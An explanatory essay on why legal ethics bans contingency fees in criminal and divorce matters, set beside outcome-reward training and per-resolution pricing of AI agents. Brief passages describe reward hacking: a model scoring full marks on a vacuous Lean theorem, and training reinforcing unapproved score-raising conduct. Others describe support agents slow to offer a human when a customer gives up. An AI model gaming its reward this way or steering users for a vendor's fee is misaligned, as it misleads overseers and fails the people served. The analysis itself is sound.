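# Why legal ethics bans contingency fees in some matters, and what that implies for AI agents rewarded by outcome

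## Payment by results in law and in AI

A contingency (or contingent) fee is a fee whose payment or amount depends on the result of a legal matter. Injured people in the United States usually hire lawyers on this basis. The client pays no fee at the start, and the lawyer takes a share, often a third, of any money the claim brings in. American lawyers may charge contingency fees for most civil claims, but not for defending a criminal case or securing a divorce. In most states, they also may not pay an expert witness a fee that depends on the verdict. Each exception rests on a theory about how payment by results distorts the judgment of someone a client or court has to rely on.

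AI developers now use results in a similar way. They train models by scoring whether a task succeeded. They also give targets to deployed agents (AI systems that act over many steps, with tools such as a browser or a code editor), and some vendors charge for each success. Whether the reasons for banning contingency fees also apply to AI depends on what the legal rules forbid and what the reward affects.

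### Hourly, flat and contingent fees

Lawyers who don't charge a contingent fee mostly charge by the hour or charge a flat fee, which is a fixed sum for the whole matter, usually paid in advance, that doesn't depend on the result. Mixed arrangements are common. A flat fee with a bonus for winning is still contingent because the total depends on the result. A graded fee is also contingent because it sets different amounts for different results, such as one amount for a good plea bargain and a larger one for an acquittal.

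Suppose an injury claim takes a lawyer 80 hours and settles for $90,000. At $300 an hour, the client owes $24,000, win or lose. A flat fee of $20,000 stays the same whether the work takes 40 hours or 140. A one-third contingent fee is $30,000, or nothing if the claim fails. The incentives differ most over one more hour of work. The hourly lawyer earns another $300 whether or not the hour is useful, and the flat-fee lawyer earns nothing more. The contingent-fee lawyer can expect to earn a third of whatever the hour adds to the recovery.

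Each of these fees therefore affects the lawyer's judgment. The official comment in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.5 Fees* (2022) warns lawyers against running up an hourly bill with wasteful procedures, and against terms that might induce them to cut their services short, as a flat fee can. North Dakota still allows both kinds of fee. The fact that money influences lawyers is therefore not enough to justify a ban on contingent fees. There must also be a reason why their influence does more harm in a criminal defense or a divorce than in an injury claim.

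### What the rules forbid

The standard American text is the *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, published by the American Bar Association (ABA). According to that text, the ABA's House of Delegates adopted the present rules in 1983 to succeed a Model Code of 1969 and the Canons of 1908. The ABA is a voluntary association of lawyers and cannot discipline anyone under the rules. A Model Rule binds a lawyer only where a state has adopted it. The earliest state adoption listed in the ABA's *Jurisdictions That Have Adopted the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018) is New Jersey's, in July 1984, and the latest is Maine's, in February 2009. All fifty states and the District of Columbia now have rules that draw at least in part on the model.

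States also change the ABA's rules when they adopt them. California's version took its present shape in 2018 and has thirteen factors for judging a fee, compared with the ABA's eight, according to Majchrzak and Rosing (2018) in *Rule 1.5*. It keeps both of the ABA's bans on contingent fees by classing the fees as unconscionable in those cases. North Dakota has both bans too, and also forbids lawyers from promising a legal assistant pay that depends on the outcome of a case.

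Model Rule 1.5(c) allows a fee to depend on the outcome unless paragraph (d) or other law prohibits it. Like any other fee, it must be reasonable. The agreement must be in writing and signed by the client, and it must give the percentage the lawyer will take at settlement, trial or appeal. It must also specify which expenses come out of the recovery, and whether they come out before or after the lawyer's share. With $9,000 of expenses on the $90,000 settlement, a one-third fee is $30,000 if the lawyer's share comes off first and $27,000 if the expenses do. The client must get clear notice of any expenses they will owe even if they lose and, at the end, a written statement of the outcome and the calculation.

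The exceptions are in Rule 1.5(d), under which a lawyer may not "enter into an arrangement for, charge, or collect" either of two kinds of fee:

- Under (d)(1), any fee in a domestic relations matter whose payment or amount is contingent on the securing of a divorce, or on the amount of alimony or support, or on a property settlement in lieu of these.
- Under (d)(2), a contingent fee for representing a defendant in a criminal case.

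The family-law ban covers only fees that depend on certain results, so it leaves some family work open. In both North Dakota and California, for example, a lawyer may take a contingent fee for collecting support that a court has already ordered. The criminal ban, which is older than the Model Rules, applies whenever the client is a defendant and covers every result, from dismissal to a shorter sentence. Neither ban has an exception for a client who understands the arrangement and wants it, although the same rule lets two firms divide a fee if the client consents in writing. Because the bans apply equally to well-informed clients, the fear that lawyers will cheat ignorant ones cannot fully explain the bans.

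Expert witnesses come under a different, looser rule. Rule 3.4(b) forbids a lawyer to offer a witness an inducement "that is prohibited by law", so each state decides what is banned. According to the comment in the version Kansas adopted, Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.4 Fairness to Opposing Party and Counsel*, a lawyer may pay an expert on terms that the law permits. But under the common-law rule in most jurisdictions, it is improper to pay an expert a contingent fee, or to pay an ordinary witness to the events any fee for testifying.

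Because the ban depends on other law, it has gaps where that law is silent or permissive. The North Carolina State Bar considered a homeowner with hail damage who had promised a public insurance adjuster (a licensed specialist who negotiates claims for policyholders) a percentage of the insurance money, and who then hired a lawyer for the trial. The bar said the lawyer could call the adjuster as an expert, because the homeowner had made the contract and the conduct rules govern lawyers. A state statute also allows adjusters to charge a percentage. The opinion lists decisions from other jurisdictions that treat such fees as contrary to public policy. The adjuster has the same stake in the verdict whoever signed the contract, so the opinion depends on whom the rule binds and has little to do with whether the testimony is safe to rely on.

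England and Wales reach similar results by statute and court guidance. Lawyers there may use a conditional fee agreement, under which the client owes the fee only in agreed circumstances such as a win, often with an uplift called a success fee. They may also take a percentage of the client's winnings under a damages-based agreement. *The Damages-Based Agreements Regulations 2013* cap that share at 25% of most damages in injury claims, 35% in employment matters and 50% in other civil claims. Section 58A of the *Courts and Legal Services Act 1990* makes conditional fee agreements unenforceable in family proceedings and in criminal proceedings, except private complaints to magistrates about statutory nuisances. Section 58AA of the same Act excludes damages-based agreements from the same proceedings. The family exclusion is wider than the American one because it covers adoption and disputes over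 children as well as divorce and money. Contingent payment of experts in civil claims is not banned outright, but it is "strongly discouraged" in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014), which cites a Court of Appeal judgment in the *Factortame* litigation. According to that judgment, quoted in an article by the psychiatrist Keith Rix for the Expert Witness Institute, a financial interest does not automatically make an expert's evidence inadmissible, but the court must learn of it as soon as possible, and judges will very rarely consent to a contingency fee.

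### How outcome reward trains a model

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. It draws each token at random, with probabilities set by its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. When the model works as an agent, some of this text is commands, such as search queries or file edits, and the model receives the results as more text. An attempt at a task is the whole sequence, from the first token to the final answer.

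Outcome reward is a training signal that scores a model only on the final result of a task. For example, a model might be given a program with a bug and a set of tests that the repaired program should pass. The model attempts the repair eight times, and the attempts differ because its output is sampled randomly. A checker, which may be a simple script or another model, gives 1 to each attempt that ends with the tests passing and 0 to the others. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with above-average scores more probable and the rest less probable. Developers repeat this over many tasks.

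The rule for the adjustment is the policy gradient:

∇θ J(θ) = E[ (R(τ) − b) · ∇θ log πθ(τ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, τ for one complete attempt at a task, and πθ(τ) for the probability that the model produces that attempt. R(τ) is the checker's score, and b is a baseline, commonly the average score on the same task. J(θ) is the model's expected score. ∇θ gives the direction of parameter change that increases the quantity after it fastest, and E is the average over many attempts drawn from the model. The update raises the probability of attempts that score above the baseline and lowers the probability of those that score below it, in proportion to the difference.

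If two of the eight repairs pass, the average is 0.25. Each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. The weight applies to the entire attempt, since the score contains no information about which step earned it. A successful run that included a shrewd diagnosis and a pointless detour makes both more probable. Over thousands of runs the detour washes out, because it turns up about as often in failures. Conduct that reliably raises the score does not wash out, whether or not the developer would have approved of it. (Process reward, a signal that scores the steps a model takes, is the main alternative.)

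In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described this method in detail in its paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, by rewarding it for following a set format and for correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems, which a program could check. The algorithm compared each attempt with the others at the same question, as in the example above. On a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from about 16% to more than 70%. *Search-R1* (2025), by Bowen Jin and colleagues, applied the same idea to an agent that could query a search engine several times before answering. The agent learned to search even though its reward depended only on whether its final answer matched the reference answer.

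A lawyer on a contingent fee works with the fee in mind, but a model in training may have no information about its score. The score comes after the attempt and changes what the model tends to do next time. A closer human parallel is a law firm that keeps the associates who win, lets go of the ones who lose, and never tells anyone the criterion. After some years the firm would be full of people with habits that win cases, both good and bad, even if none of them had ever been greedy.

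### Training reward, run-time target and outcome pricing

Results can also drive what an AI agent does after training, and people who talk about "paying AI by results" tend to conflate several different arrangements.

Rewarding outcomes in training changes what a model tends to do across situations. These changes are stored in the model's parameters, so they remain in every later use, including uses where nobody scores the outcome.

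A run-time target is a result that a deployed agent is told to achieve, such as a sales figure. It is usually a text instruction. It does not change the model's parameters, and the agent receives nothing for meeting it. The agent pursues the target because earlier training inclined it to pursue the goals in its instructions. If the instruction is removed, the target no longer applies in the next conversation. How hard the agent pursues the target, and what it will do to meet it, still depend on the dispositions it already had.

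Under outcome pricing, an AI vendor is paid only when its product achieves a defined result. The incentive acts on the vendor, a company with revenue to protect, which chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides when it should hand a customer to a human. The practice has gone furthest in customer service. *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, by the software company Sierra, lists a resolved support conversation, a saved cancellation and an upsell among the results a client might pay for. In most cases, Sierra does not charge for an unresolved conversation. Its *Outcomemaxxing*, published eighteen months later, still argues that customers should pay for outcomes and not for usage. Fin, the AI agent of the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 per outcome on top of a base plan.

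Of the three arrangements, outcome pricing is the closest to an ordinary contingent fee, because whether someone gets paid depends on the result. The run-time target is like a client's lawful instruction to a lawyer. A criminal defendant may tell a lawyer to get an acquittal, and the lawyer may try as hard as the law allows, but Rule 1.5(d)(2) forbids making the fee depend on an acquittal. Training reward has no close equivalent in the fee rules and instead resembles whatever formed the lawyer's habits before the client arrived.

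Outcome-based pricing and outcome-based training can occur separately. A vendor can charge a flat subscription for an agent whose model was trained entirely on outcome rewards, or charge by the result for one whose model was trained mostly on human ratings of its answers. In both cases, the pricing affects the model only if someone builds it into the model's instructions or training. The vendor can write the billable result into the agent's instructions, or train the next version on conversations that ended in a charge. If it does both, the same definition of success determines the bill, the instructions and the training signal.

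The fee then depends heavily on how the vendor defines the outcome. A survey of the market by CX Foundation (2026) found that almost all of these sellers charge for a "resolution" but measure it differently. Zendesk, for example, considers whether the customer makes contact again. Fin counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the issue is settled or doesn't ask for more help after an answer. A customer who gives up can therefore earn the vendor the same $0.99 as one who leaves satisfied. For sales work, Intercom charges $9.99 whenever Fin matches a prospect to the buyer's criteria and routes the person accordingly. It doesn't charge this fee for prospects Fin marks as disqualified, so Intercom earns more when its own product judges that a prospect qualifies.

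## Where payment by results is allowed: injury claims and checkable tasks

English courts treated the contingent fee as champerty, which meant backing someone else's lawsuit for a share of the proceeds. In the mid-nineteenth century, the highest courts of several American states, including Massachusetts and Michigan, banned it too. *Contingency Fee Conflicts* (Calandrillo, Deliganis and Brocato, 2023) attributes much of its later acceptance to need. Settlers who had lost their land, and then people hurt in factories and on railways, had good claims but no money for a lawyer. Maine was the last state to allow contingent fees, in 1965. They now finance about 96% of personal injury litigation in the United States, according to *Competition and Contingency Fees* (Engstrom and Holland-Stergar, 2026).

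### Why the law accepts the fee

A contingent-fee lawyer sells more than legal work. As Engstrom and Holland-Stergar explain, the lawyer also lends the client the costs of the case, which can reach five or six figures, and insures the client against defeat, because a lawyer who loses gets no fee and usually writes off the expenses as well. An injured person has one claim and may be out of work. A lawyer with forty claims can lose ten of them and still pay the rent. The fee moves the risk to the party who can carry it, and the damages supply the money to pay for that. (An acquittal produces no such fund.)

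There is some evidence that poor people do get to court through contingent fees. In *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) examined closing statements that lawyers filed in the city between 2004 and 2013 and found that claims came disproportionately from poor neighborhoods. Helland and Klerman (2024) still found higher claim rates in poorer zip codes when they included local accident rates, which may be higher in poor neighborhoods, in their analysis. Neither study could observe what the same people would have done without contingent fees.

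The other argument for the fee is that it helps align the lawyer's interests with the client's. "The lawyer gains only to the extent his client gains," Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in a 1986 case. He thought this imperfect alignment was better than the conflict that hourly fees may create. An injured client who knows no law can't supervise a lawyer's work, so it helps if the lawyer has a reason to do it well. The lawyer also has a reason to refuse hopeless claims. In a recent survey that Engstrom and Holland-Stergar cite, lawyers had turned away 53% of the injured people who approached them, up from 22% in the late 1980s.

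Critics reply that an alliance between lawyer and client may be bad for everyone else. The writer Walter Olson called it a "perfectly harmonious and efficient assault on the general public". Engstrom and Holland-Stergar answer that fraudulent and frivolous injury suits are fairly rare, and that a lawyer who earns nothing from a bad claim has little reason to bring one. This is a fair answer about worthless claims, but a weaker one about good claims that are exaggerated.

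The alignment also depends on the client wanting money. Some clients want an apology, their job back, or a guard fitted to the machine that hurt them, and a lawyer cannot take a share of these. Kritzer found in *Fee Arrangements and Negotiation* that contingent-fee lawyers strongly tend to concentrate on monetary goals when they negotiate. This does little harm in most injury claims, but in others the lawyer may be working hard and honestly toward the wrong goal.

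### Where the lawyer's interest departs from the client's

Even when a lawyer and client both want money, they can want different amounts of work done. Suppose the lawyer could earn $200 an hour on another case. With a one-third share, she gains from spending an hour on this claim only if it adds more than $600 to the recovery. The client pays nothing extra for her time, so he gains even if the hour adds only $30. A smaller percentage widens the gap. At 20%, the hour has to add more than $1,000 for the lawyer to gain.

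Settlement offers raise the same problem with larger sums. A defendant might offer $90,000 now, when a trial would bring $120,000 on average and take another $15,000 worth of the lawyer's time.

| | Settle now | Go to trial (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | $90,000 | $120,000 |
| Client's two-thirds | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Lawyer's one-third | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Lawyer's further cost | $0 | $15,000 |
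| Lawyer's net | $30,000 | $25,000 |

The lawyer does better by settling, but the client does better, on average, by going to trial. The same holds for any offer between $75,000 and $120,000. A cautious client might still take the certain $60,000, and would be entitled to, but the lawyer advising on that choice is $5,000 better off if the client settles.

Calandrillo and colleagues give a starker example. The plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning $100,000, and the trial will cost her lawyer $15,000. She should refuse any offer under $60,000, but the lawyer expects to make only $5,000 from the trial, so he does better with any settlement above $15,000. The size of this conflict depends on what the $15,000 covers. Calandrillo and colleagues assume that the lawyer never gets it back. If it is all expert and court fees, and the contract lets the lawyer reclaim them from the client's share after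 a win, the lawyer's threshold rises to $42,000 and the client's falls to $46,500, so they nearly agree. The wide conflict comes from costs that no one repays, chiefly the lawyer's own time.

The client decides whether to settle, but that protects the client less than it might. Baker (2002), in *Facts About Fees*, points out that clients hire lawyers for their expertise in matters such as valuing a claim, so a client will usually follow a pessimistic forecast. She also finds that the lawyer's own business interests provide some restraint, since a low settlement today sets a low price for the lawyer's next claim against the same defendant. Lawyers paid by the hour have the opposite temptations, to overrate the client's chances at trial and to settle late.

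### What studies of civil fees have found

*The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort* (1985) is the most careful comparison of effort, though it is forty years old. Kritzer, Felstiner and colleagues interviewed 371 hourly and 267 contingent-fee lawyers about cases drawn at random from twelve state and federal courts. They used thirty characteristics of each case, such as the amount at stake and the number of motions from the other side, to estimate how long each kind of lawyer would spend on the same matter. For a case that was average in every respect, the estimates were 49.5 hours for the hourly lawyer and 45.7 for the contingent-fee lawyer. Contingent-fee lawyers spent fewer hours on cases where the stakes were $6,000 or less. In larger cases the difference was not statistically significant and, if anything, contingent-fee lawyers spent more.

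This is consistent with the size of the fee, since a third of $6,000 is $2,000, which does not pay for many hours, even at 1980s rates. But the study measured time, not results, so it doesn't show whether the contingent-fee lawyers did too little on small claims or the hourly lawyers did too much. Also, 71% of the hourly lawyers were defending, but Kritzer and colleagues concluded that the type of fee had an effect beyond that of the side a lawyer was on.

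Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, studied limits on contingent fees, on the theory that more lawyers bill by the hour where the limits apply. They compared states with and without limits in 1992, and medical malpractice claims in Florida before and after a 1985 law restricted the fees. Tabarrok's *Give the Lawyer his Cut* (Marginal Revolution, 2005) gives the main figures. Plaintiffs in the restricting states dropped 18% of cases before trial without a settlement, against 5% where lawyers could take their usual third. Malpractice cases took 22% longer to settle in the restricting states, and settlement times in Florida rose by 13% in the 300 days after the law changed.

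The dropped cases are good evidence that contingent-fee lawyers screen out weak claims. The delays are harder to interpret because time to settlement is consistent with two explanations. Helland and Tabarrok attribute the delays to hourly lawyers who drag cases out, while Calandrillo and colleagues cite them as a sign that contingent-fee lawyers settle too fast.

Calandrillo and colleagues' direct evidence that clients lose money comes partly from Terry Thomason's study of New York workers' compensation. Claimants with contingent-fee lawyers settled more often and received less than claimants with no lawyer, though they did better at hearings. The study included no lawyers paid by the hour, and the fees may have been regulated. Estate agents provide a neater test. They keep about 1.5% of a sale, so they earn only $150 by holding out for another $10,000. When agents sold their own houses,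 they left them on the market about ten days longer than clients' houses and got about 3% more.

The New York City closing statements, however, offer weak evidence that lawyers don't routinely settle good claims at a deep discount. Of the cases they cover, 84% settled, and Helland, Klerman and colleagues found that settled and litigated cases brought in almost exactly the same average sum. Routine discounting might have produced a gap, but the evidence is weak because the claims that go on to litigation are not a random sample. In a literature review that Baker discusses, Kritzer found no empirical evidence that any type of fee makes unethical conduct more likely, although he thought the kind of misconduct probably varied with the fee.

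The conflict over effort is real, and the studies show it most clearly in small claims. Nobody has shown that contingency fees leave the ordinary injured client worse off than the alternatives would, and for many clients the alternative is having no lawyer.

### A better formula, and a market that hasn't looked for one

Calandrillo and colleagues want to keep the fee contingent but change how it grows. They favor a formula that Kevin Clermont and John Currivan proposed in 1978. If the client recovers nothing, the lawyer gets nothing. If the client recovers S after h hours of work at an hourly rate w, then

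fee = wh + x(S − wh)

where x is a small percentage, such as 10%. The lawyer first recovers the value of the time and then takes a tenth of what is left. The client keeps the other nine-tenths, so both do best at the number of hours that makes S − wh largest.

In their example, the rate is $50 an hour, ten hours produce a settlement of $1,760, and twelve produce $1,920. Under the formula, the two extra hours raise the lawyer's fee from $626 to $732, which more than covers the $100 of time, and raise the client's share from $1,134 to $1,188. Under a plain one-third fee, the same two hours would bring the lawyer only about $53, so a lawyer who weighed the fee against the time would stop at ten. The formula's weakness is that, unlike a percentage fee, it requires the client to trust the lawyer's timesheet. A lawyer who invents an hour gains $45.

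Engstrom and Holland-Stergar conclude that the market for injury lawyers is neither efficient nor competitive. Their team checked the websites of 500 plaintiffs' firms, ten chosen at random from each state, for a contingency percentage. Only 22 firms (4.4%) gave one, and nearly all of those charged about a third. Only one firm advertised that it was cheaper than its rivals. Lawyers also seem to keep the savings when their work gets easier. After Kentucky simplified its court procedures around 1980, the average case took five months instead of sixteen. Hourly clients' costs fell by about 24%, but contingent-fee clients paid the same as before.

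*Legal Fee Restrictions, Moral Hazard, and Attorney Rents* (Santore and Viard, 2001) explains how contingency percentages could stay high without collusion. It starts from the textbook solution to the effort problem, in which the lawyer buys the claim outright and keeps the whole recovery. Ethics rules forbid that, so lawyers can compete only on the percentage, and a client may be right to distrust a low one. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the recovery takes four times the effort, and that a lawyer on a one-third share puts in $15,000 of work and recovers $90,000. The client keeps $60,000. If the share is cut to a quarter, it is worth the lawyer's while to put in only about $8,400 of work. The recovery falls to $67,500, and the client keeps about $50,600, over $9,000 less than at the higher percentage.

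For a similar reason, Engstrom and Holland-Stergar oppose legal caps on the percentage and would rather have lawyers disclose in closing statements what their past clients paid and received. They add that weak price competition doesn't prove that injury lawyers earn too much. But it does mean that we can't justify allowing these fees by assuming the market will correct them. The justification has to be that the fees give people access to lawyers and that lawyer and client want the same result.

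### Proofs that a computer can check

Most of the case for civil contingent fees has no counterpart in training an AI model. A model needs no loan or insurance. It also has no other clients, so the $600 threshold doesn't apply unless the developer penalizes long attempts. But it still matters how closely the rewarded result matches the result the user wants. Outcome reward is safest where that match is close and the result is easy to verify.

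Formal proof is the clearest case of a checkable task. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a programming language. A small program checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if even one case is missing. A model that scores 1 for a proof that passes and 0 for anything else gains nothing by sounding confident. A lawyer can settle a $120,000 claim for $90,000 and seem successful to a client who doesn't know what it was worth, but a model can't get credit for proving something weaker, because the statement is fixed in advance.

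In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. By 2026, AI models had produced computer-checked proofs for some famous open problems.

The check confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement correctly translates the original question. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and subtracting five from three in the natural numbers also gives zero, so a statement copied from a textbook without allowing for these conventions may mean something its author never intended. A worse mistake is to include two conditions that no object can satisfy together. The theorem then applies to nothing, but it has a very short proof, and a model that finds that proof gets full marks.

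Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and its definitions. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, so the arrangement is still worthwhile. For the 2024 Olympiad problems, people wrote the Lean statements by hand before AlphaProof began its search.

### Customer service at 99 cents a resolution

Outcome pricing for customer service has the same appeal as a lawyer's contingency fee. The business pays nothing for failures, and both it and the vendor want customers' problems solved. But the result is much harder to verify than a proof, because Intercom's count of resolutions includes customers who just stop replying.

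Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, 450 customers say the answer worked, 150 stop replying and 400 ask for a human. At $0.99 per resolution, the vendor bills $594 for the first two groups. The business can't tell from the bill how many of the 150 found their answer. If 50 of them gave up, it has paid $49.50 for conversations that didn't help. That amount is trivial, but the incentive may matter. The vendor earns 99 cents when a customer stops replying and nothing when an unresolved conversation goes to a human, so it gains if its agent is slow to mention that a human is available.

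The effort problem also arises here, because the vendor, unlike the model, pays for computing. If another search of the help pages costs 10 cents, the vendor gains from running it only when it raises the chance of a billable resolution by more than about ten percentage points. A business that values a solved problem at $20 would want the search run for any increase above half a percentage point.

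A business that buys such an agent is better placed to check its work than an accident victim with a single claim is to check a lawyer's. The business sees thousands of conversations and can read a sample of them, call back customers who went quiet, and change vendors. But it may not bother, because a customer who gives up also saves it the cost of a human reply. Vendor and business can therefore both profit from the same failure for a while. Olson makes the same complaint about lawyers and their clients, with the general public in the customer's place.

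A business can narrow the gap through its contract. It could pay only for resolutions that customers confirm, but many satisfied customers never respond, so the vendor would want a higher price for each confirmed resolution. Or it could refuse to pay when a customer returns within a week with the same problem, but it would still pay for unresolved problems when customers went to a competitor instead of returning.

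## Criminal defense: payment only for an acquittal

Until 1969, the ABA's ethics rules did not forbid contingent fees for criminal defense. Canon 13 of the 1908 Canons permitted contingent fees "where sanctioned by law" and did not distinguish between civil and criminal cases. Lushing (1991) recounts in *The Fall and Rise of the Criminal Contingent Fee* that the delegates who adopted the Canons spent longer on Canon 13 than on any other, but none of them mentioned criminal cases. As late as 1967, an ABA committee advised that the canon applied to criminal cases.

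Courts were more hostile, mostly because they feared corrupt tactics, but they had seldom ruled on the fee itself. A 1964 monograph by F. B. MacKinnon, which guided the ABA, cited three cases against the fee. Lushing found that none of them involved an ordinary defense at trial. In the 1897 Ohio case, a lawyer had promised to use his "influence and power" to spare a client disgrace. In the 1959 Pennsylvania case, the lawyer's job was to get a convicted murderer pardoned. In the 1920 New Mexico case, the lawyer was helping the prosecution and would earn more if the defendant was convicted.

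The Model Code of 1969 nevertheless made the ban explicit. Its main reason was that a criminal defense does not produce a *res*, a fund from which to pay the lawyer. An earlier draft had condemned the fee as contrary to public policy without naming the policy. The commission that prepared the Model Rules left the ban out of its proposed final draft of 1981 and deferred to state law. The House of Delegates restored it without debate, through an amendment that the International Association of Insurance Counsel had drafted, and it remained in the final rules of 1983.

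The fact that an acquittal produces no money to pay the fee is a poor reason for a ban. It explains why a lawyer might refuse to wait for payment, but clients pay flat fees without such a fund, and lawyers may charge contingent fees for defending civil claims, where winning usually brings in nothing. The ABA's standards for criminal justice add that nobody needs the fee, because the state must provide counsel for defendants who can't afford it. That overlooks families with some money, such as one Lushing imagines that balks at paying $15,000 in advance to defend a son on a serious charge but would gladly pay twice as much if he were acquitted. In 1991 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes restatements of the law, considered a draft commentary that found the traditional reasons for the ban unpersuasive on balance, but the members rejected it.

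### The conflict over plea offers

A better reason, which the ABA had not given, concerns plea offers. Suppose a prosecutor offers 10 years to a defendant who will get 40 if a jury convicts him. If his chance of acquittal is p, his average sentence from going to trial is 40(1 − p) years. That is less than 10 only if p is above 75%.

His lawyer will earn $50,000 for an acquittal and nothing otherwise, and a trial would take another $5,000 worth of her time. If p is the chance of acquittal, a trial earns her $50,000p − $5,000 on average, so she gains when p is above 10%. Between 10% and 75%, she does better with a trial, but her client's expected sentence is longer than under the plea. At 40%, the trial is worth $15,000 to her and raises his expected sentence from 10 years to 24.

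This incentive can distort even an honest lawyer's advice. No one can measure the chance of acquittal, so a lawyer who wants a trial may sincerely come to believe that a 40% chance is 80%. Her client has little to check her estimate against.

In an injury claim, the lawyer is usually biased toward settling, because she can take a third of the settlement now and skip the work of a trial. A criminal defense produces no money to share, so the natural event to tie the fee to is an acquittal. A plea bargain then pays the lawyer nothing, which biases her toward trial.

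Other fees move the bias without removing it.

| Fee | Lawyer's net if the client pleads | Lawyer's net from a trial | When the lawyer gains from a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 on acquittal only | $0 | $50,000p − $5,000 | Chance of acquittal above 10% |
| Flat fee of $20,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | Never |
| Hourly, with $8,000 billed for the trial | Fees already earned | The same plus $3,000 | Always |
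| Graded: $32,500 for the plea, $50,000 for an acquittal | $32,500 | $50,000p − $5,000 | Chance of acquittal above 75% |

The flat-fee lawyer loses $5,000 by going to trial even when an acquittal is almost certain. Only the graded fee in the table gives lawyer and client the same threshold, because $32,500 is exactly what a trial is worth to the lawyer at a 75% chance of acquittal.

A contract could also set the lawyer's fee for plea offers before the prosecutor makes them. For a plea of s years, the client's threshold is 1 − s/40, so the matching fee is $50,000(1 − s/40) − $5,000, or $45,000 − $1,250s. The lawyer should receive $38,750 for a five-year plea and $20,000 for a 20-year plea.

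But this assumes that the client minds 40 years four times as much as 10. A man of 70 may expect to die in prison either way, in which case any chance of acquittal beats the plea. A mother whose children would still need her in ten years might refuse to risk 40 even with a 90% chance of winning. Under the $32,500 contract, the lawyer would want the man to plead guilty even with a 50% chance of acquittal, and the mother to go to trial with an 80% chance. Setting the fee correctly requires learning the client's threshold before anyone knows the evidence or the offer, and clients may not know it themselves.

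The same conflict arises at the end of a trial, when the lawyer can ask the judge to let the jury consider a lesser charge, such as manslaughter in a murder case. *People v. Garguilio*, a 2012 New York court decision, concerned an alleged fee of $75,000 due only on a complete acquittal. It points out that jurors who doubt the main charge may still hesitate to let a defendant go free, and a lesser charge lets them reject the main one without doing so. Suppose that without a lesser charge, a jury would acquit half the time and otherwise convict of murder, which carries 40 years. With one, it would acquit 30% of the time, convict on a 10-year charge 50% of the time and convict of murder 20% of the time. The lesser charge cuts the expected sentence from 20 years to 13, but it also cuts the expected value of a $50,000 acquittal fee from $25,000 to $15,000.

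### Simon, Ibn-Tamas and Winkler

Thelma Simon stabbed her husband to death in Philadelphia in May 1961. Her lawyer, Matthew Kramer, took $200 in advance and agreed to collect the rest of his fee from the husband's life insurance. Pennsylvania law barred anyone who killed wilfully and unlawfully from profiting from the death, so the insurance money depended on an acquittal. A note in Kramer's file from before the trial recorded this.

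When the case came to trial, the prosecutor offered to cap the charge at second-degree murder if Simon pleaded guilty before the lawyers had chosen a jury. Kramer told her about the offer only after they had chosen one. He didn't explain what sentence she risked, and he advised her to stand by her plea of not guilty. She first testified to something like an accident, then agreed on cross-examination that she had been on top of her husband and had brought the knife down overhand. Her account of self-defense met none of the state's three requirements. Kramer did not ask for jury instructions on lesser degrees of homicide. The jury convicted her of first-degree murder, and she received a life sentence.

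A state judge heard three days of evidence about the fee in December 1970 and ruled against Simon. Under Pennsylvania's test, a lawyer's help was effective if his course of action had "some reasonable basis" in the client's interests. Simon had always said that she killed in self-defense, and the judge thought Kramer had every reason to hope for an acquittal or a conviction on a lesser degree. The judge therefore found that Kramer's advice to refuse the plea was reasonable and that the fee had not made his help ineffective.

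In *United States ex rel. Simon v. Murphy* (1972), a federal judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania reached the opposite result. His opinion says a lawyer has a conflict of interest when he must advise a client on several courses of action and stands to benefit personally from only one of them. Kramer's fee met that definition. By advising Simon to go on, the judge wrote, "Kramer had nothing to lose but his client's life." He found that with proper advice she would have pleaded guilty to second-degree murder, and he declined to calculate how much harm the conflict had done. He granted the writ on October 25, six days after Simon had left prison on parole.

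The state judge considered whether a sensible lawyer could have given the advice, while the federal judge considered the lawyer who gave it. Advice to reject a plea will pass the state judge's test in any case where an acquittal is conceivable, which includes most of the range between 10% and 75% where the acquittal fee does harm. Simon's case was provable because the lawyer delivered the offer late, a mistake that a more careful lawyer with the same stake would have avoided.

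Beverly Ibn-Tamas was also on trial for killing her husband, a neurosurgeon who, she said, had beaten her for years. During the lunch break before she was to testify in September 1976, her lawyers handed her a contingent fee agreement for $70,000, payable from his life insurance. She became hysterical. They haggled for a day and settled on $40,000. The trial judge later ordered a new trial. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Ibn-Tamas v. United States* (1979) sets out his findings. Most concern the timing, which had wrecked her relationship with her lawyers when she most needed their help preparing her testimony. He also questioned why they had opposed a manslaughter instruction and let a possible plea drop, since either result would have cost them the $40,000. A second jury also convicted her, and she received one to five years. Because so much of the harm came from the haggling,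 the case is weaker evidence than Simon's of how contingent fees affect plea advice.

Lushing found no other case in which a defendant had won a claim of ineffective counsel based on a contingent fee. Most courts required proof that the fee had changed the defense. The leading decision is the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Winkler* (1988). Richard Winkler and an accomplice had killed Winkler's father. The family's contract with the lawyer set a fee of $20,000 regardless of the outcome, most of it from the father's estate, plus $15,000 if Winkler was acquitted and inherited. Before signing, Winkler crossed out the $15,000 and wrote in $25,000.

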